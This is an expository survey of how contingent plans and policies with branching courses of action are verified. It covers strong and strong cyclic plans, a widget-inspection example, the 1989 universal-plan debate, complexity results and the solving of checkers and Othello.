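# Verifying contingent plans and policies with branching courses of action

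## What a contingent plan is and why checking one differs from checking an argument

A contingent plan, also called a conditional plan, is one whose later actions depend on what the agent (the person or machine carrying it out) observes along the way. Ordinary directions often take this form. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, give the example of a driver who should take Western Avenue to Evanston, but use Ashland if traffic blocks Western. Emergency procedures, aircraft software and robot controllers follow the same pattern at far greater length. A person or program normally has to approve such a plan before anyone relies on it. This reviewer approves behaviour in a great many situations, though only one sequence of them will ever occur.

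According to Pryor and Collins, early planning programs assumed that the planner knows the starting conditions completely, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Under those assumptions a plan is a list of actions that a reviewer can check in order. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes this check as tracking every fact as the actions change it, confirming that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and confirming at the end that the goal holds. If any of the assumptions fails, a single list may no longer be enough, because different circumstances call for different actions.

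A branch is one possible course of the plan, determined by a sequence of observations. The driver's plan has two branches. A reviewer needs a world model, which describes the possible situations and what each action does in them, to work out what happens on a branch. The reviewer also needs a specification, which states precisely what the plan must always or never do, to judge whether what happens is acceptable. Any branch on which the plan breaks its specification is a counterexample.

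The agent seldom sees the whole situation. Rintanen's *Conditional Planning in the Discrete Belief Space* groups situations that look alike to the agent into classes, so an observation reveals only the class. The agent's belief state is the set of situations it cannot rule out. A usable plan must therefore base its instructions on what the agent can observe. For example, "Ship the part if it is sound" is useless to a robot that cannot tell sound parts from flawed ones. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) builds this restriction into a planner, which groups predicted futures by how similar they look and makes every future in a group continue in the same way.

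### The forms a plan can take

The most literal form of a contingent plan is a written tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each observation the agent might then make. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) attributes this shape to the need for a solution to cover every contingency, for which a single path to the goal is not enough.

A contingent plan can be written compactly as a table that pairs situations with actions. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) gives the example of a container that comes off a ship and has to reach a gate where trucks load. Either parking area may be full, in which case the container waits in a transit area. The rows of the table say to unload the container if it is on the ship, park it if it is at the harbour, and deliver it if it is in parking area 1. The agent looks at where the container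 is, does what the row prescribes, and looks again. Such a table is one way to write down a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent can distinguish, even if the situations aren't listed. The textbook's definition is looser and lets a policy omit situations, so the agent stops if the container arrives somewhere without a row.

Some sensible instructions do not fit in a table of this kind. One example, from *Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), is "Try the door twice, then go to another door." The closed door looks the same after one failed attempt as after two, so a rule based only on the current state of the world cannot determine when the robot should give up. The robot needs a small controller with memory. In the lecture notes *Conditional planning*, such controllers are short computer programs with a counter that marks which line the agent has reached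 and jumps that depend on observations.

An agent can also act without writing out branches. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts planners that build the complete tree in advance with online replanners. An online replanner assumes values for the unknown facts, plans as if they were true, acts until an observation refutes them, and then plans again. Many agents built on language models work in roughly this way. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the model writes a segment of a plan, the segment runs until it ends or an action fails, and the model reads the results before writing the next one. Such an agent still has a policy, in the sense that it will do something after any given history, but a reviewer who wants to see the branches will find only the current segment.

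### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

When actions can have more than one outcome, reaching the goal can mean several things. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) established the terms the field still uses in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal. A strong plan reaches it whatever the outcomes. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. At every point it can still finish, and any execution that finishes has reached the goal.

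The harbour example has a plan of each kind. The three rows given above form a weak plan, because a container that ends up in parking area 2 stays there. Ghallab and colleagues also give a seven-row table that handles both parking areas and all three transit areas and always gets the container to a gate, so it is strong. Another seven-row table is strong cyclic. It sends a container in parking area 2 back to the harbour to try again, and because this can happen any number of times, the table describes an unlimited number of branches.

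Retrying is often the right thing to do. Sardiña, in *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, mentions a gripper that sometimes misses and a driver who circles the block until a parking space comes free. *Conditional planning* uses the example of tossing a die until it shows a six. No fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough, though 26 give a better than 99% chance. This calculation assumes that every toss has a real chance of success. Nau expresses the assumption by saying that a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal on every "fair" execution. Ghallab and colleagues use a power button to show where it can fail. Pressing the button repeatedly will eventually turn the device on if the button is unreliable, but not if it is broken. The instruction is the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to know which kind of button it is. Ghallab and colleagues also warn that strong cyclic plans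 may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

When no strong plan exists, a planner can still use a "best-effort" policy, which follows a strong plan from every situation that has one and a weak plan from situations that have only a weak one. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, compute such policies, and their program also certifies the situations from which no plan can reach the goal.

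### A widget, an inspection and a missing reading

A small factory example from Draper, Hanks and Weld's *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*, which introduced the planning program C-BURIDAN, shows what checking a contingent plan involves. A robot has to paint a widget, process it, and notify the supervisor. Processing means shipping the widget if it is sound and rejecting it if it is flawed. The robot cannot see flaws, but it can see blemishes. At the start, every flawed widget has a blemish and no sound one does. Three widgets in ten are flawed.

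The robot's inspection reports either "ok" or "bad". On an unblemished widget it always reports "ok". On a blemished one it reports "bad" nine times in ten and wrongly reports "ok" the tenth time. The plan is to inspect, paint, ship on "ok" or reject on "bad", and then notify the supervisor. If painting always works, these are the possible endings:

| Widget | Report | Robot's action | Probability | Result |
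|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | ok | ship | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | correct |
| flawed | bad | reject | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | correct |
| flawed | ok | ship | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | a flawed widget goes out |

The plan therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97, against 0.7 for the best plan without an inspection, which is to ship everything. The plan has three possible endings but only two branches, because the robot sees only the report. After "bad", its belief state contains only flawed widgets, while after "ok" it contains both flawed and unflawed ones, with about a 4% chance (0.03 out of 0.73) that the widget is flawed.

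The order of the steps matters. Because paint covers blemishes, if the robot paints first, every widget passes inspection, the robot ships them all, and the probability of success drops back to 0.7. Inspecting, painting and shipping on "ok" are each as reasonable as before, so a step-wise check, which covers only the action chosen in one situation and not what follows, can miss the error. A multi-step check catches it by following whole courses of events, including how each action changes later situations.

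The figure of 0.97 also depends on what the model includes. When Draper and colleagues add a one-in-twenty chance that painting fails, the same plan's probability of success falls to 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215.

Suppose the inspection sometimes returns no reading, for example because the camera has lost power. The model cannot represent this case, because it defines an action as reporting exactly one of its listed observations. Under the rule for choosing branches, a step runs as long as its label does not conflict with what the robot has observed. A missing report conflicts with neither "ok" nor "bad", so a robot following the rule literally would both ship the widget and reject it.

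How much missing readings lower the plan's 0.97 probability of success depends on how often they occur and what the robot does when they do. The original plan and its model include neither fact, so the new probability can't be calculated from them alone. We again ignore painting failures and assume that one reading in ten goes missing, regardless of whether the widget is flawed. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.943 if the robot ships the widget when a reading is missing, 0.903 if it rejects the widget, and 0.873 if it jams.

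Missing readings are a common engineering problem. The lunar robots of Huang and colleagues classify the effect of each action as verified, refuted or unverified. They need the third value because a camera sometimes doesn't have the relevant part in view, and a forced yes or no would then produce false confirmations. The robots can take reversible actions on assumed preconditions, but the preconditions must be verified before anything irreversible, such as handing over cargo. Under that rule, a widget robot with no reading would inspect the widget again or hold it back instead of shipping it unverified.

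### How branches multiply and how they merge

A plan with two branches is easy to read. But suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which can lead to any of three observations. It then has 3 to the 20th power, or 3,486,784,401, branches. A reviewer who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need about 6,600 years. At the same rate, a 20-step argument would take 20 minutes. Checking each decision once, instead of each branch from start to finish, helps little because the tree still contains about 1.74 billion decisions.

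Checking can still be manageable because many branches lead to the same place. For example, a robot in a long corridor might move one tile forward, stay where it is, or slip one tile back at each step. Twenty steps again give 3.5 billion possible histories, but the robot can only end up on one of 41 tiles. If its next action depends only on which tile it is on and how many steps it has taken, the reviewer has 400 combinations to check (1 + 3 + 5 and so on up to 39). If the action depends only on the tile, the whole plan is a table of 39 rows.

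Draper and colleagues present rejoining branches as one of their contributions. In the widget plan, the branches split at the inspection and rejoin when the robot notifies the supervisor. Earlier planners let branches split but never rejoin, and one of them made a new copy of the goal for every new set of circumstances. Merging is now routine. In *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026), a robot's planner treats every contingency it has already solved as a destination, so a new branch only has to reach the nearest solved one. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) similarly reduces repeated work in software by storing the answers to subproblems that recur.

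Merging two histories that end on the same tile assumes that they leave the robot in the same situation, which is false if only one of them has drained the battery. Whoever draws up the table decides which differences matter, and the rows do not show which ones they left out.

Reading the rows one at a time does not check the plan either, because actions that are harmless on their own can together form a loop, as "send the container back" and "park it" do in the strong cyclic harbour table. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states that a policy solves its problem exactly when it has an action for every situation it can reach short of the goal, never enters a dead end, and never runs forever. A program can test all of this by following the arrows from row to row. The corridor has at most 1,200 arrows, three for each of the 400 combinations, so a complete multi-step check is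 easy there even though no one could read the branches.

### What an argument shows and a plan does not

A linear argument is a chain of inferences in which each step follows from earlier ones. A reader can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises just by checking each step against those before it, though the premises may still be false.

A plan is a set of instructions without the reasons for them. A reviewer cannot tell whether the row "in parking area 1, deliver" is correct or disastrous just by reading it. To accept the plan, the reviewer needs an argument that every branch meets the specification and that there are no other branches. People can write such arguments, and computers can check them. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) does this for plans without branches, using Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It starts from a result about single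 actions and extends it by induction to plans of any length, so a plan that passes the test is certain to solve the problem as defined by a formal description of the starting state, the actions and the goal. The proof does not show whether that description fits an actual warehouse or harbour.

One could object that proofs branch too, and that a contingent plan is just a proof by cases with an unusually long list of cases. A proof that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even, for example, can treat even *n* and odd *n* separately. The 1976 proof of the four colour theorem had well over a thousand cases, and a computer had to work through them.

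The two differ in how we know that the list of cases is complete, and the objection is right that the number of cases doesn't separate them. A proof that treats even and odd numbers separately relies on the theorem that every whole number is one or the other, and that theorem is part of the proof. A plan that branches on whether an inspection reports "ok" or "bad" relies on a claim about a camera and its wiring, which no definition can make true. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that their planning program, Cassandra, has to be able to enumerate the contingencies, and that it assumes all sources of uncertainty and all their possible outcomes are known. Modellers leave things out for good reasons as well as bad ones. *Conditional planning* gives the examples of a basketball robot, whose designer cannot capture the exact physical properties of the ball and the robot's hands, and a coffee robot,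 whose designer could record who drinks coffee after lunch but would gain nothing by it.

A defender of the objection can reasonably reply that adding a branch labelled "anything else" makes the list complete by logic alone, because every report is either "ok", "bad" or neither. Engineers do this, and the action the plan prescribes there, such as stopping or asking a human, is a fallback action. Huang and colleagues describe spacecraft software that carries out procedures validated before launch and goes into a safe hold when events fall outside them. They argue that such procedures cannot list every combination of contingencies a lunar base might produce. The hold keeps the machine safe, but the work does not get done. In their tests with unforeseen faults, the prewritten procedures completed none of the missions, while their replanning system completed 20 of 21.

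The catch-all has two weaknesses. The reviewer must judge whether stopping is acceptable in circumstances that nobody has described, and the catch-all only takes effect if the agent notices something unusual. If a widget has a flaw that leaves no blemish, the inspection finds no blemish and correctly reports "ok", so the robot ships the widget. This is an unlisted branch, a course of events that neither the plan's authors nor its reviewers considered, and the robot can't tell it from a listed one.

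Approving a contingent plan therefore means checking that all the branches are listed, that each one is acceptable, and that the world model is right. The widget plan can fail any of these checks while passing the others. The missing reading is a failure to list a branch. Whether the listed branches are acceptable depends on the specification. C-BURIDAN's task was to succeed with probability at least 0.8, which the plan does comfortably. If the requirement had been never to ship a flawed widget, the third line of the table would have been a counterexample. The world model is wrong if flaws and blemishes do not go together. If 2% of all widgets were flawed but unblemished, in addition to the original 30%, the probability of success would fall from 0.97 to 0.95, even though every observation was listed and every sum was correct.

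Strictly speaking, a missing outcome is also an error in the world model, though it deserves its own question because the remedy is different. A catch-all branch can handle an unforeseen report, but no instruction in the plan can correct a false belief about what the reports mean. Someone has to look at widgets to correct that. *Tycho* (2026), a system that learns the rules of puzzle games by playing them and then plans with those rules, separates evidence that a plan fits the rules from evidence that the rules are right. Replaying a planned route through the learned rules shows that the route is consistent with them, but not whether they hold for moves the system has never seen. Ghallab and colleagues say more generally that no model is perfect, and conclude that an agent needs some way to change its policy when events depart from the prediction.

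A more faithful model also tends to make a plan harder to read. If each of the 20 steps can produce a fourth observation, "no reading", the number of branches grows from 3.5 billion to 1.1 trillion.

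## The dispute over plans that cover every situation

A table with one row per situation is far shorter than a tree of branches, but someone still has to fill in every row. In the late 1980s, planning researchers disagreed about whether this was possible for any task of real interest.

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) presents a planner for robots that must respond sensibly when the world interferes with them. People had previously programmed such reactions by hand, but this planner produces them automatically. It receives a goal but no starting situation, so it has to specify a reaction for each situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. In one example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over or moves them. A fixed list of actions fails as soon as the baby disturbs the blocks, but a robot with a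 universal plan checks where the blocks are and continues from there.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions. A primitive action is one the agent can carry out immediately, so "stop and work out what to do" does not count. *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) printed Ginsberg's attack on universal plans, replies from David Chapman and Schoppers, and an answer from Ginsberg.

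### The counting argument

Suppose a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, giving 2^n situations. A universal plan assigns one of *a* actions to each situation, so there are a^(2^n) different universal plans. Descriptions *k* bits long can specify at most 2^k plans. To specify every plan, *k* must therefore be at least 2^n × log₂ a, which is the number of bits needed to write out a table listing the action for each situation.

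With 40 sensors and four actions, there are 2^40 situations, about 1.1 trillion. A table that lists an action for each situation takes two bits per row, or 2^41 bits in total, which is about 275 gigabytes. For almost every plan, no notation can make the description much shorter than the table, because descriptions 20 bits shorter can specify at most one plan in 2^20, about one in a million. Each extra sensor doubles the table, so at 60 sensors it takes about 288,000 terabytes.

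Ginsberg counted circuits instead of bits. The robot may take any combination of its *a* actions at once, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) plans. In a circuit with *g* gates, each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each gate input and each action connects to one of g + n signals. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits. To match the number of plans, *g* must grow exponentially with *n*. Accepting roughly the right action doesn't avoid this growth, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act has to be this large. With 40 sensors, Ginsberg's formula gives about 15 billion gates for a typical decision about whether to act.

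Ginsberg anticipated the objection that nobody wants a typical plan, since most of these functions prescribe nonsensical actions. He argued that Schoppers had to show that the useful plans were exceptions. One of Ginsberg's test cases was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for the task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg objected that a sensor that reports "take action 1 now" makes any plan small by moving the work of choosing actions out of the plan.

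The baby makes a universal plan harder to write. After losing the same block twice, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and which is wiser depends partly on whose baby it is. Chess is difficult in a similar way. A player who threatens the queen can put off planning for some of the opponent's replies, but a universal plan needs a response to all of them, and moving one piece by one square may completely change the right response.

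The article's conclusion is milder than its subtitle, "An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea". Ginsberg denied that an agent could prepare for every situation, but not that it could prepare for all the reasonably likely ones, or even the vaguely likely ones. In the remaining situations, the agent would have to plan again on the spot. A reviewer who approves a table that lists "plan again" as a fallback action also approves whatever plan the planner later produces, a problem Ginsberg did not discuss.

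### Structure, memory and caches

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, accepted the arithmetic but denied that it had much to do with planning. The count shows that an *arbitrary* function of many inputs needs an enormous circuit. Chapman objected that the same reasoning would rule out vision, since a picture has many pixels, and business data processing. Both are possible because they are not arbitrary functions. Many combinations of inputs never occur, and the rest fall into groups that a program can treat alike.

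Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of lettered blocks. Its visual system places and moves a few markers on the scene, and a circuit of 152 gates controls both the markers and the block moves. To fetch a block, Blockhead marks one with the right letter, moves another marker to the top of the pile above it, and puts the topmost block on the table. It repeats this until the wanted block is clear, then adds that block to the copy and goes on to the next letter. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, and it acts correctly in all 45! (about 10^56) of their arrangements.

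Nobody could test 10^56 arrangements one by one, but a reviewer can still be confident that Blockhead works, because each pass through the loop removes one block from above the wanted one. Blockhead works the same way whatever the blocks' letters or order, so arrangements that differ only in those respects don't need separate treatment.

The 152 gates leave out the visual system, which in the demonstration read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation's data. This raises the question of whether Blockhead repeats Nilsson's trick. Chapman replied that the visual operations, such as finding an object or moving a marker to the next one, are general and, apart from reading letters, suit many other tasks. This seems a fair answer to the charge of cheating, though the gate count still understates the machinery involved. Blockhead also remembers where it put its markers, so it can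 act differently on identical sensor readings and strictly falls outside Ginsberg's definition. Chapman treated memory as a separate reason why Ginsberg's count does not apply, and cited a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

Chapman conceded that Pengi, a video-game program that he wrote with Philip Agre using the same approach, was blind to certain kinds of novel situation. He also argued that because the people who use plans are intelligent, a plan need only give instructions where the right course isn't clear. Such plans are much shorter, but a reviewer who reads one sees only part of the behaviour and has to trust the user's good sense for the rest.

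Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, called the dispute a trade-off between time and space. Stored reactions save thinking time but take up memory, and Schoppers defended using more memory, though not to the extreme. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, found some common ground. Pure reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while caching plans cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning.

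Five years later, Schoppers (1994) objected in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that Ginsberg had treated the sensors as independent, although many combinations of readings cannot occur. If block A is on block B, for instance, B is not on A. Even when only the *w* situations that can arise are counted, the size of an average plan still grows almost as fast as *w*. But with *N* blocks there are about N^N situations, and Schoppers's actual universal plans grew only as N³. For nine blocks, those figures are 387 million and 729, leaving constant factors aside. Schoppers attributed the slower growth to variables, which let one rule about "the block on top of the one you want" cover every block that might be there.

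Ginsberg's theorem is sound, and it rules out any general method for compressing universal plans. But Blockhead and the N³ result show that a policy can be small even when it covers a huge number of situations. The exchange left open how to tell whether a new task has such a policy.

### What complexity theory added

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström observed that the papers in the debate had not settled the question formally, and they proved a result that does not depend on counting typical plans. They showed that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, planning problems in general cannot all be given universal plans that are small, choose each action quickly, and reach the goal whenever it is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" mean that size and time are polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The polynomial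 hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes built by alternating "there is" with "for every". Most complexity theorists believe that these classes are all different, so that the hierarchy does not collapse.

The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. The robot's actions set the values and tick off satisfied clauses, and the goal is to tick every clause. Because the particular puzzle appears only in the starting situation, a single universal plan would have to handle every puzzle with *n* variables. If that plan were small and fast, running it for at most 8n³ + 2n steps would solve any of them, and the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse by a theorem of Karp and Lipton. The actions in the proof have at most two preconditions and never undo anything, so even very simple domains can be hard.

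Giving up either requirement makes the task trivial. A gigantic decision tree answers quickly, while a planner that replans from scratch at every step needs little memory but may take very long. Jonsson and Bäckström warn that the second option can also fail to reach the goal. In their example, a robot has to make *p* true and can also switch an irrelevant fact *q* on and off. When *q* is on, its planner returns "switch *q* off, then make *p* true". When *q* is off, it returns "switch *q* on, then make *p* true". Both plans work, but a robot that carries out only the first step before planning again will toggle *q* forever. A step-wise check would not detect the problem, since each action begins a valid plan. Always choosing a shortest plan prevents the loop.

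Researchers usually study the difficulty of finding a plan by asking how hard it is to decide whether one exists. Rintanen (2004) finished answering this in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* for plans that must reach the goal with certainty, or with probability 1 if they involve retrying. In each row of the table, the problem is complete for its class, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

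| Planning problem | Class | What is enough to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| known start, predictable actions | PSPACE | polynomial memory, however long it takes |
| uncertain outcomes, everything observable | EXPTIME | exponential time |
| uncertain start or outcomes, nothing observable | EXPSPACE | exponential memory |
| uncertain outcomes, some things observable | 2-EXPTIME | doubly exponential time |

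"Exponential" means growing like 2^n for a problem of size *n*, and "doubly exponential" means growing like 2^(2^n). Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations. Classical planning needs only polynomial memory, even when the shortest plan passes through most of the situations, because a program can repeatedly guess an action, update the current situation and discard the previous one.

Branching makes planning take more computation because the planner no longer makes all the choices. The planner chooses an action, the environment determines the outcome, and the planner chooses again. The plan has to succeed for every possible series of outcomes. Computer scientists model this game against the environment with alternating machines, which accept an input if the planner can choose actions that lead to acceptance whatever the outcomes are. Alternating machines with polynomial memory can solve exactly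 the problems that ordinary machines can solve in exponential time. The planning problem can also be solved directly by listing all the situations and working backwards from the goal.

Hidden information also makes planning harder because the planner has to track the agent's belief state, the set of situations the agent might be in, instead of a single situation. Ten facts allow 2^1024 − 1 belief states, and recording one can take 1,024 bits instead of ten. If the agent observes nothing, the plan is still a plain list of actions, but the search runs over belief states and may need exponential memory. With partial observation, the planner has to search over belief states and also prepare for every way the world might respond. Rintanen shows that if every action has only one outcome and only the starting situation is in doubt, the problem drops back to PSPACE with full observation and EXPSPACE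 with partial observation.

Requiring a minimum probability of success can make the problem harder still. Rintanen cites a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the problem is undecidable when there are no observations and no limit on the plan's length, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case.

### Allowing only a few branches

A natural response is to limit the branching, as planners for Mars rovers have done. In *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Bonet (2006) studied plans with at most *k* branch points along any one path. Bonet's example is Mastermind, in which one player guesses a secret sequence of colours and the other reports how many colours are in the right position and how many are right but misplaced. Normally each guess depends on the earlier answers. With three positions and three colours, numbered 0 to 2, the fixed guesses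 2-0-0, 2-1-0 and 2-2-1 are enough to identify any of the 27 codes, so the plan needs no branches.

Limiting the number of branch points seems to make plans harder to find in the worst case. When everything is observable, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete with unlimited branching but EXPSPACE-complete with at most *k* branch points. Between branch points the agent follows a fixed list of actions without using what it sees, so the planner must again reason about belief states to find a list that works in every situation the agent might be in. With partial observation, and conditions that can refer to what the agent knows, the bounded problem is complete for 2-EXPSPACE, which allows doubly exponential memory. Bonet's hardness proofs assume that branching is an explicit action in the plan, and the paper leaves open whether they hold without this assumption.

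The problem is much easier if the plan must also be short. For plans of polynomial length with full observation, Bonet places it at level 2k + 4 of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. A limit on branches can still be worthwhile when the plan may be long, because the reviewer has fewer cases to check, although the planner has to do more work to find the plan.

### Checking a plan that already exists

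A reviewer only has to judge a plan, not find one. A plan with 20 steps and three possible observations at each has about 3.5 billion branches, but 20 digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, can specify any one of them. If the plan fails on that branch, the reviewer can confirm the failure by replaying those observations in the world model, no matter who found the branch or how. If the observations don't determine everything that happens, the counterexample must also give the starting situation and the outcome of each action, which adds little to its length.

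Nobody knows a comparably short certificate that would work for every *good* plan. Problems where a "no" answer always has short, easily checked evidence form the class coNP. In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, Lang and Zanuttini place the checking of ordinary policies without loops in this class. Any logical formula can be turned into a plan-checking problem in which chance sets each variable to true or false and the specification requires the formula to come out false. The plan meets this specification exactly when no setting of the variables makes the formula true. Short certificates for all good plans would therefore give short proofs that such formulas can never be true, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

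Loops allow a counterexample to be much longer than the policy itself. Lang and Zanuttini point out that a policy with *m* instructions and *n* yes-or-no variables has at most m × 2^n configurations, each being a place in the program and a value for every variable. A run that visits the same configuration twice could repeat forever, so if the policy always terminates, no run is longer than this. With 1,000 instructions and 40 variables, the limit is about 1.1 quadrillion steps. No reviewer could read a counterexample of that length, but a program can still look for one by guessing the outcomes as it goes and storing only the current configuration and a step counter, which here needs 50 bits. Checking is therefore in PSPACE, the complexity class that also comes up in proposals to review plans through debate between AI systems.

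These complexity classes measure effort relative to the length of what the reviewer receives, so a compact policy can be hard to verify. A program can check a full table by following the transitions from row to row, which takes time roughly proportional to the table's size. A short program can represent the same table without listing its rows, so the reviewer has to recover the cases or find an argument that covers them all. The same problem arises with neural networks that store policies for aircraft collision avoidance.

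Lang and Zanuttini studied a compact form of policy, programs whose instructions depend on what the agent *knows*. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) gives one for Minesweeper. It has one line per square, "if the agent knows there is no mine here, click", and repeats until the board is clear. The program is easy to read, but to run a line the agent has to work out what all the clues together imply. Without loops, checking such programs is one level above coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. With loops, it is EXPSPACE-complete, and a run can last on the order of 2^(2^n) steps. Zanuttini and colleagues note that the shortest policy of all is the statement of the problem, with a planner to work out each action when the agent needs it. A reviewer learns almost nothing from that statement about what the agent will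 do.

These are all worst-case results, which mean that no efficient method is likely to handle every plan but leave open how hard a particular plan is to verify. A short argument is enough to verify Blockhead's loop, despite its 10^56 arrangements. But a small change in what a plan has to achieve can matter a great deal. Jonsson and Bäckström report a theorem by Bart Selman that at least one blocks-world goal has no small, fast universal plan that always reaches it in the fewest possible moves, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because it only has to build the stack, in any number of moves.

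## Checkers and poker: strategies with too many branches to read

Strong play in checkers and poker seems to depend on a vast number of particular cases, and nobody has found an argument as short as the one for Blockhead that would verify a strategy for either game. Researchers have still verified complete strategies for checkers and for one form of poker, though each is far too large for anyone to read. They could do this because the rules of a game specify everything that can happen in it.

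A game strategy is a contingent plan whose observations are the opponent's moves and, in card games, the cards. A game is "weakly solved" when someone has found the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. It is "strongly solved" when someone has found the result for every position that can arise. A player who follows the strategy from the start needs only a weak solution, because the game will never reach the positions it leaves out.

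### One reply for the program, every reply for the opponent

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their proof gives a program a strategy that never loses, whichever colour it plays. A single loss by a program following the strategy would be a counterexample.

A proof that Black can avoid losing needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, but it must cover every move White could make. Schaeffer and colleagues had Black open by moving from square 9 to square 13 and showed that Black gets at least a draw against each of White's seven possible replies. To show that White can avoid losing, they had to consider all seven of Black's opening moves but needed only one adequate reply to each. In all, they had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

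Suppose two players make four moves in all, with three choices each time. There are 3^4 = 81 possible games, but checking a strategy for the first player takes only 3 × 3 = 9, because the strategy fixes the first and third moves. Checking a strategy for the second player also takes nine. The two sets share one game, the one in which both players follow their strategies, so 17 games are enough to prove that the result is a draw. With *b* choices per move and *d* moves, the number of games to check for each strategy falls from b^d to about b^(d/2). For 20 moves with three choices each, that is 59,049 games instead of 3.5 billion.

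The saving comes entirely from the strategy's own moves. A plan that branches only on observations gets no saving, because the world determines which branch is followed each time.

### Solving checkers from both ends

Halving the exponent was not enough for checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a search from the opening alone would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even on assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic. That would have taken more than a lifetime on the computers of 2007, so they also worked backwards from the end of the game.

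Their program first found the result of every position with one piece on the board, then with two, and so on. Each analysis led either to a position with fewer pieces, whose result the program already had, or to a repetition, which is a draw. The finished databases cover all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer and fit into 237 gigabytes. Checkers players must capture when they can, so games reach the databases quickly.

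A second program searched forward from the opening. It kept a tree of the unfinished proof, picked the positions whose results would help most, and sent them to other computers to solve. The stored tree has about 10 million positions, each of which required a search of roughly 10 million more. The forward search so examined around 10^14 positions, or about one in every five million positions in the game.

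The complete proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so Schaeffer and colleagues stored only the top of the tree. When a game reaches the end of a stored line, the program searches again from there, which takes about two minutes. So part of the verified plan is a procedure for working out the next move. Unlike the "plan again" entry in Ginsberg's tables, this procedure requires little trust, because the original computation already established that a suitable move exists.

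Merging positions also needed care. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but whether a later repetition counts as a draw depends on the earlier moves. A program that ignores this can wrongly record a position as drawn, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to develop a better algorithm.

### Trusting the computation

No person can read the checkers proof, so anyone who accepts it trusts the programs, the computers that ran them and the disks that hold the results. Schaeffer and colleagues recognised early on that bugs and data-transmission errors could corrupt the work. They verified every result and ran consistency checks, and some of the computations have also been independently verified. When they compared the main lines of play with published human analysis, they found errors only in the human analysis.

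They also argued that one wrong result 40 moves from the start would almost certainly leave the final answer unchanged. This supports the claim that checkers is a draw, but it gives less assurance that the strategy is sound. If the program has recorded a lost position as drawn, it may play into that position and lose when a different move would have kept the draw.

Takizawa (2023) found in *Othello is Solved* that Othello, with about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The program spent much of its computing time on positions that its quick estimate rated as clearly won or lost, some of which were very slow to solve. Takizawa suspects that the estimates have systematic errors in positions that seldom come up in real games, and concludes that a proof cannot skip branches merely because they look decided. Nearly all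 the calculations ran on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors. Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults are still possible, and has published the code and results so that others can repeat any part of the work.

Repeating a computation is a demanding way to check it. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) distinguishes a stored solution, which a program can use to play, from a proof certificate, which contains whatever else an outsider needs to verify the solution. Some certificates are short enough to check by hand. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives one such strategy for each side of a small version of chess. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) solves Go on small boards under a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board. Because a move's legality depends on the whole game so far, a certificate would have to record how play reached each position,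 and nobody yet knows how to do this. The proofs also grow about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board, so a 6×6 board is still out of reach.

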